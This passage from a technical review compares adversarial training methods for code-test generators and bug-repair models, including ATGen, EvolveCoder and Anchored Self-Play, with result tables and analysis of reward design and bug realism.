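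The improvement came from accuracy. For the larger model, the share of valid tests nearly tripled, while the share of those tests that caught the bug fell from 54% to 48% after training without the adversary and to 50% with its adaptive mode. There is no sign that the valid tests became stricter overall, but the drop doesn't prove that they became easier. An untrained tester writes valid tests mostly for tasks it understands, where it is also more likely to spot the bug, and training adds valid tests for harder tasks.

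The best evidence for stricter tests comes from the hardest third of the programs. On these programs, about 304 in total, the adaptive adversary raised the 7-billion-parameter tester's share of usable tests from 18.42% to 21.05%, a gain of eight programs, although slightly fewer of its tests were valid.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison under three training configurations. The adversary improved the accuracy of the expected outputs in all three, by 2.5, 1.2 and 5.7 points. The share of revealing inputs rose by 1.1 and 1.5 points in two configurations and fell by 1.2 points in the other. As in Code-A1, adding an opponent had a more consistent effect on accuracy than on bug-finding.

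Searching longer for programs that evade the tests changed this balance. The first row of the next table shows the version without an adversary under the same settings.

| Maximum tries | Evading programs | Revealing inputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | – | 46.87% | 71.56% |
| 10 | 17.1% | 47.96% | 74.09% |
| 20 | 23.0% | 49.50% | 72.99% |
| 30 | 23.7% | 49.94% | 70.69% |

Raising the limit from 10 tries to 30 increased the share of revealing inputs by 2.0 points but lowered the share of correct outputs by 3.4 points, leaving it below the level reached with no adversary. Li and colleagues don't report usable tests for the longer searches, but multiplying the two shares gives about 35% at both 10 and 30 tries. The harder programs therefore probably made the tester trade correct outputs for revealing inputs, with no overall gain. Longer searches were also adding little,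 since the last ten tries raised the share of evading programs by less than a point.

Li and colleagues also tested a cheaper way to get evading programs. They told GPT-4o-mini to write code with subtle, hidden flaws that would pass the tester's test. With these programs, the share of usable tests was 32.71% in adaptive mode and 30.73% in unconditional mode, compared with 36.22% and 34.57% with sampled programs. Both testers trained on deliberate flaws did worse than the one trained with no adversary, which reached 34.02%. The evaluation programs contain GPT-4o-mini's natural mistakes, so the evaluation favours testers trained on such mistakes, but those are also the faults that a tester for model-written code has to find.

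### Training a coder on the tests

Li and colleagues tested whether better tests make a better coder by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write programs with rewards from one of three fixed testers: the 7-billion-parameter ATGen model, UTGen or the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The coder trained with ATGen's tests scored highest on both APPS and Codeforces.

The training curves show how the weaker testers failed. The coder's reward was the average of a format score, a score for using the right tags, and the share of tests passed. With the untrained tester, this reward levelled off at about 0.7 within the first 50 steps. The coder had perfect format and tag scores by then, so the pass rate must have been about 0.1, because (1 + 1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.7. A rate this low fits a tester whose expected outputs are mostly wrong, rather than one that writes trivial tests, which would have produced a high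 pass rate. In the main evaluation, only 27% of this tester's tests were valid.

The reward kept rising with ATGen's tests. After step 50, the pass rate on them was substantially higher than on UTGen's tests, where it stayed low with no clear upward trend. The higher pass rate could mean that ATGen's tests were easier, but the coder's better benchmark results suggest that the extra reward was informative. The experiment shows the value of accurate tests, but it doesn't show whether the adversary's harder programs affected the coder, because it doesn't include the ATGen tester trained without an adversary.

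Best-of-N selection on APPS gives a similar result. With ten tests, the selected program was correct 35.00% of the time using ATGen, 30.67% using UTGen, and 38.33% using human-written tests. Using more than ten ATGen tests did not improve the result further. Li and colleagues attribute this to a reward that scores each test separately and so does not encourage varied tests.

### Revising the tests while the programs stay fixed

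*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reverses ATGen's arrangement by keeping the programs fixed and revising the tests. Ruan and colleagues collected 64 programs per problem from eight models, then had a language model write new tests over three rounds, guided by which programs passed the existing ones. The share of programs that passed every test fell from 43.80% to 31.22%. The programs never changed, so the coder can't have caused this fall, but stricter tests may not be the only cause. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 11 to 35, the set of problems grew from 18,803 to 21,642, and wrong tests also lower the pass rate. A filter removes tests that fewer than 10% of the programs pass. This catches many impossible tests but not those that match a common bug, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee correctness. Training Qwen3-4B on the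 tests from each round gives better evidence of their quality. Its average score on a group of coding benchmarks was 44.8 before training, 46.6 with the original tests and 49.0 with the final ones, so many of the added tests were probably valid and useful.

### Planting bugs and repairing them

In Anchored Self-Play, a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, edits a correct program to introduce a bug and then tries to repair it. The model doesn't write tests in either role; a fixed suite of trusted tests checks both steps. The training set contains 900 tasks from BigCodeBench.

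A planted bug is valid if the program still runs but fails at least one test. The model then makes four repair attempts, each of which earns 1 if the repaired program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The reward for planting the bug is

- −1 if the bug is invalid,
- 1 if between 25% and 75% of the repairs succeed,
- −0.2 if all of them succeed or none does.

With four repair attempts, a bug earns the full reward if one, two or three succeed. The rule excludes trivial and impossible bugs, but it does not require a bug to be one that a programmer or a language model would make.

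Training with this reward alone initially worked as intended. A frozen repairer's success rate fell as the bug writer trained, so the bugs were getting harder. The repairer's success rate against a frozen bug writer rose as the repairer trained.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* introduces BugSourceBench to measure whether this skill carried over to realistic bugs. The benchmark has 127 tasks, each with bugs from four sources: people editing correct programs, people editing faulty drafts from GPT-5-mini, and the natural mistakes of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and of gpt-oss-20b. The tasks and tests are identical across sources, so differences in the repair rate come from the bugs. During self-play, repair rates on these bugs rose at first and then declined, most clearly on the two sources that involved people. The paper interprets the decline as drift towards bugs that are difficult but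 unrealistic.

A second measure compares the planted bugs themselves with a reference set of bugs. A separate model converts each edit, from correct program to faulty one, into a list of numbers called an embedding, in which similar edits get similar numbers. The score is the average similarity between a planted bug and the most similar bugs in the reference set. This similarity is only a rough guide to whether the planted bugs are realistic.

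### Anchoring to reference bugs

Anchoring uses 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources but from tasks not used in the evaluation. The bug writer receives a small bonus when its edit resembles these bugs more than its recent edits did, and a small penalty when it resembles them less. The repairer also trains on some of the reference bugs. The table gives the repair rates in percent.

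| Training | Human | Human-edited drafts | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Repairer only, with reference bugs | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Self-play without anchoring | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Planted bugs were more similar to the reference set under anchoring than under ordinary self-play, and the average repair rate was 7.0 points higher. The gain on human-written bugs was only 1.3 points, or less than two tasks. Most of the improvement was on the two models' mistakes, and it depended on which bugs the reference set contained. When the set contained only human-written bugs, the repair rate on gpt-oss-20b's mistakes was 11.0%, slightly lower than under ordinary self-play.

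The reference bugs alone don't explain the result, since the repairer that practised on them without self-play averaged 27.9%. Each part of anchoring also had little effect by itself. Adding only the reference bugs to the repairer's practice raised the self-play average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and adding only the similarity reward raised it to 30.9%.

Unanchored self-play scored higher on human-written bugs (63.7%) than the untrained model (58.3%), although the paper's abstract describes its performance on them as degrading. The training curves show this decline from an earlier peak. The researchers chose checkpoints using separate validation tasks, which may have kept the worst of the decline out of the main results.

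Another experiment gave the bug writer and the repairer separate weights. Unanchored self-play averaged 19.6% with separate weights and 20.9% with shared ones, so using two models did not prevent the drift, which the paper attributes to the reward. With anchoring, the averages were 34.8% with separate weights and 35.5% with shared ones. The paper doesn't explain why the unanchored shared-weight average of 20.9% is well below the 29.1% in the main results for what seems to be the same method.

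### What carries over to a tester

Unrealistic faults are a direct danger when training a tester. ATGen's experiment with deliberate flaws, which trained a tester, suggests the same danger as the drift in self-play. ATGen avoids the problem by using natural mistakes from an untrained model. UTRL and Code-A1 are also partly protected, because they reward their coders for passing tests and never for writing bugs.

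Simple artificial faults are a risky substitute for real bugs. When Anchored Self-Play restricted the bug writer to a fixed set of code alterations, the repairer averaged 23.4% across the four sources, lower than before training. A tester trained on such programs could improve its mutation score without getting better at finding real bugs.

Code repair doesn't have the conflict between validity and bug-finding, because the repairer never predicts an expected output. Reference bugs could make a tester's opponents more realistic, but the tester would still need a reference solution or trusted tests to learn which outputs are correct. The repair rates also don't measure whether tests become weaker or stricter, because the tests never change.

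Fixed tests also limit which faults either system can use. In Anchored Self-Play, a planted bug that the trusted tests miss counts as invalid, and the bug writer loses a point. ATGen likewise discards any faulty program that passes all the human-written tests. Both rules keep correct programs from being treated as faulty, but they remove the bugs for which a new test would be most valuable.
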